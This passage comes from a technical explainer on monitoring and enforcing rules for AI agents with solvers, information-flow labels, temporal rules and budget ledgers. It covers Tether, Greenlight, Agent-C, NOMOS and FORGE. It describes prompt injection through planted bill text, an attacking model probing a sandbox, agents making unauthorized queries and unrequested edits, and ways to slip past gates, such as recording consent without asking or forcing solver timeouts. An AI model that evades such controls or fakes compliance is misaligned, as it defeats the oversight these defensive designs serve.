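- Once the agent has observed Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data, it can't change any protected file except caches, even one on the list of exceptions.
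- Secret data stay on local hosts, and Sensitive data reach only local hosts and the application's own services.
- The agent sends nothing to a blocked host.
- If the task comes with a list of allowed hosts, the agent can contact only those, local hosts and the application's own services.

These proofs are about abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", whereas the agent issues shell commands. A component called Isolate runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's calls to the operating system, and translates them into abstract actions. Isolate itself has no proof of correctness. Sistla and colleagues tested it with randomly generated workflows and with a model prompted to break out. Early versions missed hard links, for instance, which give one file a second name. In a test with ten tasks, the attacking model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over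 three versions.

The researchers then replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks of programming and system administration tasks. For comparison, they ran Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent in which a language model, here Claude Sonnet 5, reviews commands.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
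| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The result is impressive, but the comparison favours Tether. The 344 attacks are only those in which Tether could trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues left out runs that used databases or background processes, and attacks whose harm is in the content, such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. By their count, 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other would need a language model to inspect the content. They also refined the policy on runs from these benchmarks, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. On the larger benchmark, LinuxArena, the model with the policy came close to Tether. It caught 143 of 145 attacks and blocked 1.7% of harmless runs, while Tether blocked 5.0%.

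Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, which a company may well want to stop. Another 17 came from commands such as a search through every folder, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their content. The invariants held in all of these cases, but a proof that a policy excludes certain outcomes doesn't limit how much legitimate work the policy blocks.

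### AWS Greenlight

In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a commercial service for writing, checking and enforcing rules for agents. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, Greenlight denies access to all tools and network destinations until a team allows them. A language model drafts rules from materials the team selects, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and paths by which an agent could reach resources it isn't approved to use. Once the team approves the rules, Greenlight deploys them to a gateway or a sandbox outside the agent.

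Before accepting a change, the team can also see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. If the purchasing company wanted to lower the threshold in R2 to $800, a solver could confirm that the new rule is stricter, but that is already obvious. Last month's orders would show how many purchases between $800 and $1,000 the change would have held up. The solver is still necessary for attacks that nobody has tried yet, because recorded calls can't reveal much about them.

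Strands Box, the sandbox that can enforce Greenlight's rules, uses a rule language called Dogwood. Sistla and colleagues, whose own system competes with it, point out that Dogwood logs events but doesn't label files. A rule against uploading a copied file therefore needs one version for a single copy and another for two copies in a row, and neither version catches a longer chain. A broader rule could block every file written after the agent read the server list, but it would also block harmless ones.

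AWS describes Greenlight's guarantees in two different ways. ITWeb reports that chief executive Matt Garman said in his keynote that mathematical logic rules out misinterpretation and "any way an agent can break a specified rule". He argued that an error rate of 0.1% leaves only about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 steps. (The figure is closer to 37% if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task.) Shawn Bice of AWS was more careful. He told the Czech magazine Computertrends that the proof holds only for the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled, and called Greenlight one tool among several.

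Bice's version is the accurate one. Garman's claim about breaking rules is defensible if "specified rule" means the formula and the enforcement works, but his claim about misinterpretation is not. A language model drafts the rules from ordinary documents, and it can misread those documents before any proof begins. Bice gives the example of a rule that an airline's agent must never leave a passenger stranded. Someone has to decide whether a passenger with a seat on tomorrow's flight counts as stranded, and the proof will hold for whatever definition they choose. Bice also said that when legal and finance teams want contradictory rules, Greenlight can help find the contradiction, but people have to resolve it.

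Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of Greenlight. Delta Air Lines and the mortgage technology firm LoanLogics have announced plans to use it, but that isn't evidence that it works. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026), the Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout advises customers to think about independent assurance when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent's runtime and the security controls. She was discussing AWS's agent controls in general, but her advice fits Greenlight, which drafts, checks and enforces the rules. A useful evaluation would start from policies whose correct decisions are known, then count how many drafted rules get a decision wrong and how many legitimate calls they block.

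## Checking one proposed action with a solver

Suppose the purchasing company has tested its rules in this way and put the agent to work. Earlier orders have committed $3,200 of the $5,000 budget, and the agent now requests a $900 order from an approved supplier. The enforcement point has to decide whether to allow this call.

### From tool call to verdict

Before running place_order, the harness passes the function's name and arguments to the gate and waits. In the design that Winston and colleagues tested, a domain expert writes a schema for each tool beforehand, listing the variables the gate needs and the condition that must be true. For place_order, the variables would include the amount, the supplier's status, the approval and the sum already committed. A tool that no rule restricts, such as a catalogue search, has an empty schema and skips the check.

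The gate then takes the amount from the call, the supplier's status from the supplier register and the committed sum from the ledger. The card fee isn't known yet, so the gate enters it as a range from 0 to 3%. It combines these facts with the negated rules and sends the query to the solver.

If the solver returns "unsat", the harness runs the function. After any other answer, the harness sends the model a refusal and a reason in place of the tool's result. The model can then change its request or refer the matter to a person. Winston and colleagues allow up to three revisions before control returns to the user, so that the agent doesn't loop forever.

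### The query for a $900 order

In SMT-LIB, the solvers' input language, the check of R3 takes five lines:

```
(declare-const fee Real)
(assert (>= fee 0.0))
(assert (<= fee 0.03))
(assert (> (+ 3200.0 (* 900.0 (+ 1.0 fee))) 5000.0))
(check-sat)
```

The language puts each operator before its arguments. The first line declares the fee rate as an unknown number, and the next two give its range. The fourth line is the negated rule, which states that $3,200 plus the order and its fee comes to more than $5,000. The last line is the command for the solver to return its verdict.

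A fee of 3% on $900 is $27, so the total is at most $4,127. It could exceed $5,000 only if the fee were above 100%, which the range excludes. The solver returns "unsat", so R3 holds for every possible fee.

The other two rules are simpler. R1 holds because the register lists the supplier, and R2 holds because $900 is not above $1,000. The gate can check all three rules at once by replacing the fourth line with "NOT R1 OR NOT R2 OR NOT R3". A result of "unsat" then means none of them can fail. Three separate queries take slightly longer but show which rule caused a refusal.

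### An order of $1,760

Suppose the agent instead requests a single order of $1,760, which a manager approved this morning. R1 and R2 hold again. Without the fee, the total is $4,960, which is within the budget. At 3%, the fee is $52.80 and the total is $5,012.80. The solver therefore returns "sat" with a counterexample, which could be fee = 0.03 or any other rate above about 2.27% that the fee can take. A test that tried only fees of 0, 1 and 2% would have missed the violation, because the total at 2% is $4,995.20.

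The refusal sent to the agent can now include the possible total of $5,012.80 and the fee that would produce it. An order of up to $1,747.57 would pass. The original order would also pass if the card company confirmed a 2% fee and the gate received that figure from a trusted source.

Here a programmer could check only the 3% fee instead of using the solver, because the total always rises with the fee. The solver is more useful when the worst case is hard to see in advance, for example with a tiered fee schedule or several orders at different rates.

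The form of the query also affects what explanation the gate can return for blocking a call. Winston and colleagues don't negate the rule, so their gate blocks a call when the solver returns "unsat", a result that includes no example values. They send the agent an unsat core, which is a small set of formulas that can't all be true together. For an unapproved order of $1,200, these might be the amount, the missing approval and R2. A core identifies the rule that caused the refusal, while a counterexample gives a concrete case in which the rule would fail.

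### Where the facts come from

The proof for the $900 order depends on the $3,200 figure being correct. If the ledger is missing a $1,000 order from ten minutes ago, the real commitment is $4,200, and another $900 exceeds the limit whatever the fee. The solver would still return "unsat", because nothing in the query indicates that the figure is wrong.

A gate gets its most dependable facts by reading a database directly, through a connection the agent can't influence. The entry may still be outdated or wrong, but the agent can't substitute a different value. Similarly, the monitor built by Palumbo and colleagues derives a user's name and roles from validated credentials, so claiming to be an administrator in a message has no effect on them.

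Facts can also come from the results of the agent's earlier tool calls. *NOMOS* takes its facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims. If the purchasing agent wrote "the manager has approved this", such a gate would ignore the sentence, but it would accept an entry that the approvals register returned.

A genuine tool result can still contain text that an attacker planted. *NOMOS* addressed this in simulated banking tasks with a rule that allowed payments only to people the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history, not to payees found only in a bill the agent opened. The gate refused every payment to the attacker's account, and the attackers' success rate fell from 46.5% to zero over 288 attacked runs. The rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill file. In eight of the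 288 runs, the agent still sent the injected payment to a known payee, which the rule permits.

For facts that exist only in the conversation, Winston and colleagues use a language model, GPT-4o, to read the dialogue and fill in the variables. If an employee writes "my manager is fine with it" and the model sets "approved" to true, the solver will prove compliance even though no register records the approval. A wrong entry in the ledger would have the same effect. This arrangement still has an advantage over a model that judges the whole call, because the model answers narrower questions and a reviewer can later see which value it got wrong.

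Contradictory facts are as dangerous here as in the analysis of a whole policy. If the gate gives the solver both the current supplier register and an old copy that disagrees with it, the solver returns "unsat" and the gate permits an order of any size. The gate therefore needs the same preliminary check that the facts are consistent. Winston and colleagues' form of the query is safer in this case because "unsat" blocks the call.

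Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the facts faithfully describe the events, dependencies and identities that the policy uses, and if every relevant action passes through the monitor.

### Formulas that solvers may not decide

Some kinds of formulas are decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the right answer. For other kinds, no such procedure exists, and a solver may return "unknown" or run until it reaches its time limit.

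| Kind of formula | Example | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic | 3200 + 900 × (1 + fee) > 5000 | decidable |
| Finite choices | the supplier is one of 40 on a list | decidable |
| Products of unknown whole numbers | units × price in cents, both unknown | no procedure for all cases |
| Quantifiers over an unlimited set | every possible order has a matching invoice | "unknown" is possible |
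| Some string rules | a reference matches after replacing characters and converting digits to a number | "unknown" is possible |

Arithmetic is linear when the formula multiplies unknowns only by fixed numbers. The $900 query is linear because the amount is known. If the company checked the policy for all amounts at once, the query would contain amount × fee, a product of two unknowns. A procedure exists for deciding such formulas over the real numbers, although it can be very slow. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution, but solvers still settle many individual cases.

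Checking a single call is easier than checking a whole policy because the gate can fill in most values before it runs the query. It can also replace "for every approved supplier" with the 40 names in the register. Anand and colleagues set a fixed limit on the length of a sequence, which similarly turns "at some earlier step" into a finite list of alternatives.

Palumbo and colleagues avoid the problem by using Datalog, which always returns an answer on a finite set of facts. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor. But Datalog works only from known facts and treats anything it can't derive from them as false. That suits R2, where a missing approval should count as no approval, but it suits the card fee less well, because someone would have to work out the worst case and supply it as a fact.

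Even a decidable formula can take too long to solve, so every gate needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when the solver reaches it. The gate should refuse the call, because it permits actions based on a proof and a timeout doesn't provide one. If the gate let calls through after a timeout, an attacker could get a forbidden order past it by making the query difficult, perhaps with a very long string in one of the arguments. The gate should also refuse the call if the solver returns "unknown", crashes or can't parse the query. Refusals will delay some legitimate orders, which the company can send to a person. If one rule causes many timeouts, it probably needs a simpler formula.

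### Z3 on an airline's rules

Winston and colleagues tested solver checks on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, which come with 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy. They ran each task four times, with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, playing both the agent and the customer.

The researchers first tried to translate the policy automatically, then settled on a version that people had corrected. When a model wrote SMT-LIB directly, its output contained syntax errors and undefined symbols. Sending the solver's error messages back to the model fixed the syntax, but the resulting 50 to 60 lines left out many rules. Amazon's automated reasoning service produced about 600 lines that covered around 95% of the policy, according to a language model judge, but many of these rules were too weak. For example, one formula allowed a customer to cancel within 24 hours of booking, but no formula prohibited later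 cancellations.

No formula settles whether a customer may cancel a booking made three days ago. As with a missing approval, the query form that Winston and colleagues use lets the cancellation through, while a negated query would refuse it. With the negated query, the gate permits only what the rules show to be allowed. This is safer when a policy leaves exceptions unstated, but it would also block legitimate actions that the policy never mentions.

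Winston and colleagues closed such gaps by hand. With the finished gate, the share of data-changing calls that were invalid fell from roughly half to 29%, but the agents also made fewer correct calls. Task success improved slightly, and the agents became more consistent. When a task had to succeed in all four runs instead of one, the success rate fell by 26% with the gate and 40% without it.

Of the calls that passed the solver, 29% were still invalid. "Invalid" here appears to mean that a call differs from those the benchmark expects, so booking the wrong flight would count even if no rule forbids it. Other invalid calls may come from facts that GPT-4o misread or from formulas that were still too weak. Winston and colleagues don't separate these causes. They also used the benchmark to find and repair some of the weak formulas, so the gate would probably do worse on tasks it was not tuned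 on.

### Rules about the order of calls

Many rules concern what the agent has already done, such as identifying a customer before opening that customer's account. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, first published in December 2025, introduces Agent-C, a system with a small language for these rules. Its most important predicates are Before, which requires an earlier call, and After, which requires a later one. The *AgentLTL* framework (2026) also verifies an agent's sequence of calls, and uses this verification in training as well as enforcement.

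Suppose the company numbers its orders and gives the agent a function called check_approval, which looks up an order in the approvals register. In a slightly simplified form of Agent-C's language, R2 becomes:

Before(place_order(order = x, amount = a), a > 1000, check_approval(order = y), y = x AND result = "approved")

This means that if the agent places an order above $1,000, it must already have looked up the same order and received "approved". Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, which adds the phrases "for every" and "there is" to ordinary logical formulas:

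The agent may place an order above $1,000 only if it looked up the same order at an earlier step and received "approved".

Agent-C records the calls made so far as facts about numbered steps, adds the proposed call as the next step, and has Z3 check whether all the formulas can be true together. If the agent's first call places order 17 for $1,760, no earlier step shows that the order was approved, so Z3 returns "unsat" and Agent-C rejects the call. If the first call looked up order 17 and returned "approved", the purchase can follow as the second. Z3 keeps what it derived in previous checks, so it doesn't start over with each new call.

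Agent-C checks the rule without negating it, and "sat" permits the call. This makes sense for After rules. Suppose the agent must record every order in the ledger after placing it. The entry is missing immediately after the purchase, but the agent can still add it, so Agent-C only requires that some continuation would satisfy the rules. This test would be wrong for the card fee because the agent chooses its later calls but not the fee, so the order has to be acceptable at every possible rate.

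An After rule also has a limit, because no solver can make the model record the order. If the agent tries to stop before making the ledger entry, Agent-C ends the run with an error instead of marking it as compliant.

#### Generating a different call

After rejecting a call, Agent-C has the model generate another. With an open model, where Agent-C has access to the probabilities of the next tokens (pieces of text), it generates the function's name, then the arguments one by one, and runs the solver once the call is complete. If the call fails the check, Agent-C deletes the text back to the function's name and continues from there. With a model available only through a company's interface, it has to discard the whole attempt and resend the full prompt.

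For the small open model Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, deleting only the failed call wasted about 23 tokens per use of the model, while starting over wasted about 498. If every attempt fails, Agent-C gives the model an error message instead of a tool call.

In one retail task, Qwen3-8B first tried to open a customer's order. Agent-C rejected the call because the rule required an earlier step to identify the customer, and none had. The model then looked up the customer by name and postcode and completed the task.

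#### Results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5

The developers tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They also gave each domain 17 adversarial tasks, in which a user tries to do something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another customer's order. Conformance is the share of runs that broke no rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 date from the second half of 2025, so newer models may break fewer rules on their own.

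| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | GPT-5 alone | Either model with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, ordinary (115) | 93.0% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Retail, adversarial (17) | 23.5% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Airline, ordinary (50) | 70.0% | 71.3% | 100% |
| Airline, adversarial (17) | 47.1% | 78.4% | 100% |

Overall, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The developers measured conformance against their own formulas, which Agent-C also enforced. The 100% scores therefore show that the enforcement worked as designed, but not whether the developers mistranslated or left out any rules.

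An agent can easily satisfy one of these formulas without obeying the policy. When the policy requires the customer's explicit consent, Agent-C requires an earlier call to action_confirmed, a tool the agent itself calls to record that the customer agreed. The agent can therefore satisfy the formula by calling the tool without asking the customer. Generating new calls until one passes could encourage this, since recording consent is an easy way to get past a rejection.

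With enforcement, task success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Averaging the domain results, weighted by the number of ordinary tasks, gives lower figures, with rises from 66.1% to 69.3% and from 61.0% to 64.3% respectively. Some of the gain may come from the scoring, because a completed task counted as a success only if the run also conformed. These results are reasonable evidence that enforcement did not hurt these two models on these tasks, but weaker evidence that it helped them.

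With the open model Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it, an increase of 44%. The extra 147 seconds include both solving time and the time the model spent regenerating text after rejections. The developers limited each Z3 check to two minutes. Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 returns "sat", so it rejects the call if the check times out.

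#### A rule that blocks its own precondition

Rules about the order of actions can also leave an agent unable to act. When *NOMOS* had a language model extract rules from a policy, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication. The blocked tools included the two lookups that perform the authentication, so the agent could never start. A solver that only checked whether the rules were consistent would miss this problem, since an agent that makes no calls satisfies them all. The company would also have to check, for each tool, whether some permitted sequence of calls includes it.

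*NOMOS* detects such rules by comparing them with the tools' definitions. Its checks found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer, and repaired or rejected those rules. Other candidates referred to arguments that a tool doesn't accept, or required customers to confirm before the agent could look up a flight's status.

### Causal history instead of a list of calls

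A chronological list shows that one call came before another, but not whether the two were related. Suppose a company requires a security scan before its coding agent publishes a program. The agent scans the code, edits it and publishes it. A plain Before rule accepts this, although the scan didn't cover the edit. Palumbo and colleagues wrote a policy for Microsoft's coding assistant Copilot Chat that requires the scans to come after the edits and to cover what the agent is about to publish.

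Their tool, FORGE, which first circulated as PCAS or the Policy Compiler, stores an agent's history as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, and an arrow leads from one event to another that may depend on it. Before an action, the monitor follows the arrows backward and collects everything that could have influenced it. It then evaluates rules such as this one:

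Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". The monitor blocks action `a` if the action sends something outside the company and depends on both untrusted input and secret data. Further rules pass these labels along the arrows, so an event that depends on a tainted event, through any number of steps, is also tainted.

The graph matters most when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent reads an untrusted document while another, which has had no contact with it, sends a customer an invoice. If all events were kept in a single list, a rule that blocks external mail after any agent has read an untrusted document would stop the invoice. In the graph, no arrow connects the two events, so the invoice can go out. The graph helps less with only one agent, because FORGE treats each new message from a model as dependent on everything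 in the conversation it received. This avoids missing connections but can block harmless actions.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the graph on a system of five agents that investigates the side effects of drugs. Each agent session needed its own approval from a supervisor before it could query a database of drug labels. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 runs. With FORGE, they made none and still reached the right answer in all 15 runs. A rule that accepted any earlier approval would have been too weak, because one session could have relied on an approval that the supervisor gave to another.

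On τ²-bench, FORGE raised task success, averaged across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The airline results differed widely between models, with GPT-5.2 improving from 63.0% to 77.5% and Gemini falling from 82.5% to 81.0%. The airline rules depend partly on the customer's wording, while the retail rules mostly use data from the system.

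## Encoding budgets and resource limits

Rules about the sequence of calls depend on whether some earlier call took place, but R3, the purchasing company's $5,000 limit, depends on the total spent so far. Several orders can therefore break R3 together even if each is within the limit, so the gate needs a running total that is correct at every decision.

### Two orders that each pass alone

The agent originally planned to place a $900 order and then an $850 order, with $3,200 already committed. The $900 order passes on its own, as the earlier query showed. The $850 order also passes on its own, since it would bring the total to only $4,075.50 at the highest fee. Without fees, the two orders also fit together, for a total of $4,950.

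To check both at once, the query needs a separate unknown for each fee, because the rates may differ:

3200 + 900 × (1 + fee1) + 850 × (1 + fee2) > 5000

The solver returns "sat". If both fees are 3%, the total is $5,002.50, which is $2.50 over budget. Every counterexample has a rate above about 2.7% on both orders, because the two fees must add up to more than $50 to exceed the budget. If the agent cuts the $850 order to $847, the highest possible total is $4,999.41 and the solver returns "unsat".

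A company could avoid keeping a running total by capping each order separately, but this blocks some plans that are within the budget. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books three hotel nights on a budget of €2,000. A cap of €600 per night keeps the total within the budget, but it blocks a first night at €900 followed by two at €500, which would cost €1,900. A cap on each order also can't guarantee that the total stays within the budget unless the company limits the number of orders.

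### The condition for admitting a call

A first attempt at the rule might be that the money spent plus the price of the new order must not exceed the budget. But the price isn't the full cost, because the card fee is unknown, so the gate has to use the highest possible cost. "Money spent" also leaves out orders that the gate has admitted but the card company hasn't charged yet. And some activities keep costing money after the agent stops, such as rented servers that take ten minutes to shut down. With these corrections, the gate admits a call only if

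spent + reserved + worst-case cost of this call + cost of stopping safely ≤ budget

Here "reserved" is the worst-case cost of all admitted calls whose final charge hasn't arrived. The cost of stopping is what the company would still have to pay if it halted the agent right after this call. It is zero for office supplies. A call can raise this cost, for instance by renting another server, so the gate must use its value after the call.

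This condition is enough, by an induction like the one in Tether's proofs. Suppose that spent, reserved and stopping costs together are within the budget. The condition admits a call only if their sum stays within it. When the charge arrives, the gate moves it from "reserved" to "spent", and the sum can't rise because the charge is no larger than the reservation. The total therefore stays within the budget after any number of calls, provided that each worst-case figure is an upper bound and all spending goes through the gate.

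Where the upper bound comes from depends on the resource:

| Resource | Worst case for one call | Who has to respect it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1 | the gate |
| Money | price plus highest fee, or a spending limit on the payment | the payment provider |
| Tokens | bound on the input plus maximum output | the model provider |
| Time | the timeout | the harness |

The bound has to cover failed calls too. Ciliberto and colleagues apply it throughout a call, including while the agent waits for an answer, because a search that times out may still cost money.

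### Two agents and one balance

Suppose two agents share the remaining $1,800, and each proposes a $1,000 order at the same moment. The gate for agent A reads $3,200 from the ledger and proves that the order's worst case of $1,030 fits. The gate for agent B does the same before A's order appears in the ledger. Both proofs are correct for the figures they used, but together the orders could cost $2,060, which is more than the $1,800 left.

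To prevent this, checking and reserving must be one indivisible step, so that no other reservation can happen between reading the balance and changing it. A database can do this with a lock or a transaction. The gate can run the solver, check the other rules and work out the worst-case cost before locking the ledger, so the locked step needs only an addition and a comparison.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Free |
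|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $3,200 | $0 | $1,800 |
| The gate admits agent A's $1,000 order | $3,200 | $1,030 | $770 |
| The gate refuses agent B's $1,000 order | $3,200 | $1,030 | $770 |
| Agent A's order settles with a 1.5% fee | $4,215 | $0 | $785 |

In the last row, settlement replaces the reservation with the actual charge and frees the $15 that the fee didn't use. Settlement can also make the plan to order for $900 and $850 feasible. If the fee on the $900 order is $24.50 or less, the gate can admit the $850 order unchanged.

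If the connection fails after the agent sends an order, the charge may still arrive, so the reservation has to stay. The payment ledger that Ciliberto and colleagues describe records the limit of each payment before it sends the instruction to the payment provider, because a ledger of receipts would miss payments that are still under way. A retry reuses the identifier of the first attempt, so the provider treats both as the same payment. The ledger never removes or lowers an entry, so it still covers charges that arrive after the agent has finished. The drawback is that it would keep the unused $15 in the table above locked.

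For each payment, the proof uses this chain:

amount charged ≤ limit set at the provider ≤ limit in the ledger

Adding up all payments shows that the total charged is at most the total in the ledger, which the gate keeps within the budget. The left inequality depends on the provider. If the provider lets charges run slightly over a limit, the ledger has to record the limit plus that tolerance. The right inequality depends on keeping the payment credentials away from the agent, which could otherwise issue payments that aren't in the ledger.

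### A model with 273 states

Induction covers any number of calls and any amounts. Another way to check a budget's logic is to build a small model of the system and visit every state it can reach. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, did this for an agent that plans, calls tools and learns. The model has 273 reachable states, and five properties are true in all of them. Two of these are that the agent acts within its budget and that no tool call runs without a permit from a separate control component, even when several tools run in parallel.

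Soni also wrote five deliberately broken versions of the model, and the checker found the shortest counterexample for each. This is a useful precaution, because a checker with a bug might report success on anything. (A separate model of the agent's memory in the same paper happens to have 273 states as well.)

The result is a good test of the design but weak evidence about a deployed agent. Tracking a $5,000 budget in whole dollars would take 5,001 values for the balance alone, so a 273-state model must represent spending far more coarsely. Soni acknowledges that the proof covers only a bounded scope, that the running code may differ from the model, and that all the results come from the project's own tests.

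### A reserve for shutting down

Ciliberto and colleagues work through the cost of stopping for an agent that runs computing jobs in the cloud. The bill so far is b, the running jobs cost at most r per minute, and shutting them down takes up to h minutes. The system must satisfy

b + r × h ≤ budget

at every moment, so that it can always afford the shutdown. The inequality remains true during the shutdown itself. After u minutes, the bill has risen by at most r × u, but the remaining shutdown time has fallen by u minutes, which lowers the reserve by the same amount.

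Suppose an agent has a budget of $500, and its jobs cost at most $1 a minute and take up to ten minutes to shut down. A controller that checks the bill every five minutes needs $15 left in the budget before it waits for the next check, $5 to cover the wait and $10 to cover a shutdown. It can therefore wait if the bill is no more than $485. If the bill has reached $490 by the next check, the controller stops the jobs, which adds at most another $10. Without the reserve, the bill could reach $500 before the shutdown began and $510 by the time it finished.

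Suppose the agent has spent $480 and asks to start more jobs, which would double the rate to $2 a minute. The shutdown could then cost $20, so the condition is just satisfied and the gate admits the call. But the controller can now wait only if $30 remains, so it has to stop all the jobs immediately, which is safe but achieves nothing. A company would probably want the gate to require the larger margin before admitting new jobs.

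The example assumes reading the bill takes no time. Cloud bills often lag behind use, so a real controller would have to calculate an upper bound on spending from its own record of running jobs. The contract also reserves time for the shutdown to finish before the agent's deadline.

### Delegating part of a budget

An agent may pass parts of a task to other agents, each with its own share of the budget. Total spending stays within the first agent's budget if these shares add up to no more than that budget minus the first agent's own costs.

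If the parent has $1,800 left, it can give $1,000 to one child and $800 to another. Each child then checks purchases against its own share, so the children don't need a common ledger for every order. However, unused money can remain with a child that no longer needs it. If the first child finishes after spending $200, the other can't place a $900 order until the parent collects the unused $800 and passes some of it on.

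*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) proves that this rule is enough to enforce budgets at any depth of delegation. An agent without children stays within its budget because a tracker checks its consumption. If all of an agent's children stay within their budgets, the rule ensures that the agent and its children together stay within the agent's budget. Repeating this step upwards from the lowest level covers the whole tree. Retries don't change the result because they draw on the same budgets.

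Their budgets have six parts, and each part must satisfy the rule separately. In one example, an orchestrating agent divides its budget among three children:

| | Rounds | Tool calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's budget | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| Researcher | 15 | 50 | 100,000 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| Coder | 10 | 35 | 50,000 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
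| Tester | 5 | 15 | 10,000 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the children | 30 | 100 | 160,000 | 210 | 5 | 2 |

The division is valid, but it leaves the orchestrator no rounds or tool calls for its own work. A program can find such problems in a single pass over the tree before any agent starts.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) applies the same rule while agents run. It gives each agent a contract that limits tokens, calls, time and cost. Before dividing its budget, a parent agent reserves part of it, typically 10 to 15%, for coordination and surprises, and whatever a child doesn't use returns to a common pool. In 50 trials with a researcher, an analyst and a report writer, the allocations never added up to more than the parent's budget. But in one trial, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The rule only ensures that the limits add up correctly, so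 another mechanism has to keep each agent within its own limit.

### Token budgets

That agent could exceed its limit because the number of tokens a language model call uses is known only after the call ends. Ye and Tan distinguish two ways to apply a limit. A soft limit shows the agent how much of its budget is left and relies on it to economize, which models often fail to do when the budget is tight. A hard limit is a monitor outside the agent that adds up consumption after each action and halts the agent when the budget runs out. Ye and Tan note that such a monitor can't prevent a single large call from exceeding the budget.

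To refuse the call beforehand, the gate needs an upper bound on its cost. The harness can count or estimate the input tokens, and most interfaces accept a maximum for the output. Assume prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A call with 20,000 input tokens and at most 4,000 output tokens costs at most

20,000 × $4/1,000,000 + 4,000 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.08 + $0.08 = $0.16

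A budget of $1.00 therefore covers six such calls, for a total of $0.96. If the gate settles after each call and the model produces only 1,000 output tokens, each call costs $0.10. After eight calls have cost $0.80, a ninth still fits, but the gate has to refuse a tenth because $0.90 plus $0.16 exceeds the budget.

The calculation underestimates the maximum cost for an agent that resends the whole conversation with every call. If each answer adds 4,000 tokens to the next input, every call can cost $0.016 more than the one before. Five calls then cost up to $0.96, and a sixth could bring the total to $1.20. The gate has to recalculate the bound for each call from the actual input.

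In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) measured how well such bounds work. Khan's software library estimates input tokens from the request's length in bytes. It doubles the estimate for Anthropic's models because, in the worst case, the plain estimate was too low by a factor of 1.88. By default, the library reserved about four to six times the actual cost of calls. With a fivefold reservation, an agent with a $1.00 budget whose calls cost $0.10 each would have to stop after six calls, leaving $0.40 unspent. Asking the provider for an exact token count brings the reservation close to the actual cost but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call.

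The bound also depends on the provider, and fails if prices rise during a session or if the provider reports too few tokens and the gate frees money that is still owed. According to Khan, reasoning models are a serious exception because providers bill for the hidden reasoning tokens these models produce before answering, but don't count them towards the output limit. This may vary between providers and settings, so an operator should check what the limit covers before relying on the formula.

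### Overruns and attempts to prevent them

Ye and Tan cite a research system in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification. Nobody had set a limit, and the bill came to $47,000. A monitor that stops an agent one call too late would have been enough here. Refusing calls in advance matters more when a single call is expensive compared with the budget, or when many agents act at once.

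Khan collected 63 such incidents from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects for building agents, covering 2023 to 2026. Khan found them by searching for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and two people independently classified the results with high agreement. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. Retry loops were the most common mechanism in the wider collection of 110 entries, though the two people agreed only moderately on the mechanisms. The collection shows that overruns happen in many independent projects, but not how often, because, as the paper states, Khan looked for projects with this problem.

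Eleven of the entries concern delegation to several agents, where two agents can draw on the same money, as with the two $1,000 orders. Khan's library uses the compiler to detect this mistake. It is written in Rust, a programming language that can limit a value to at most one use. Once a program splits a budget between two agents, it can't use the original budget again, and it won't compile if a later line tries to. The library still enforces the dollar limit at run time with ordinary arithmetic, reserving part of the budget before each call.

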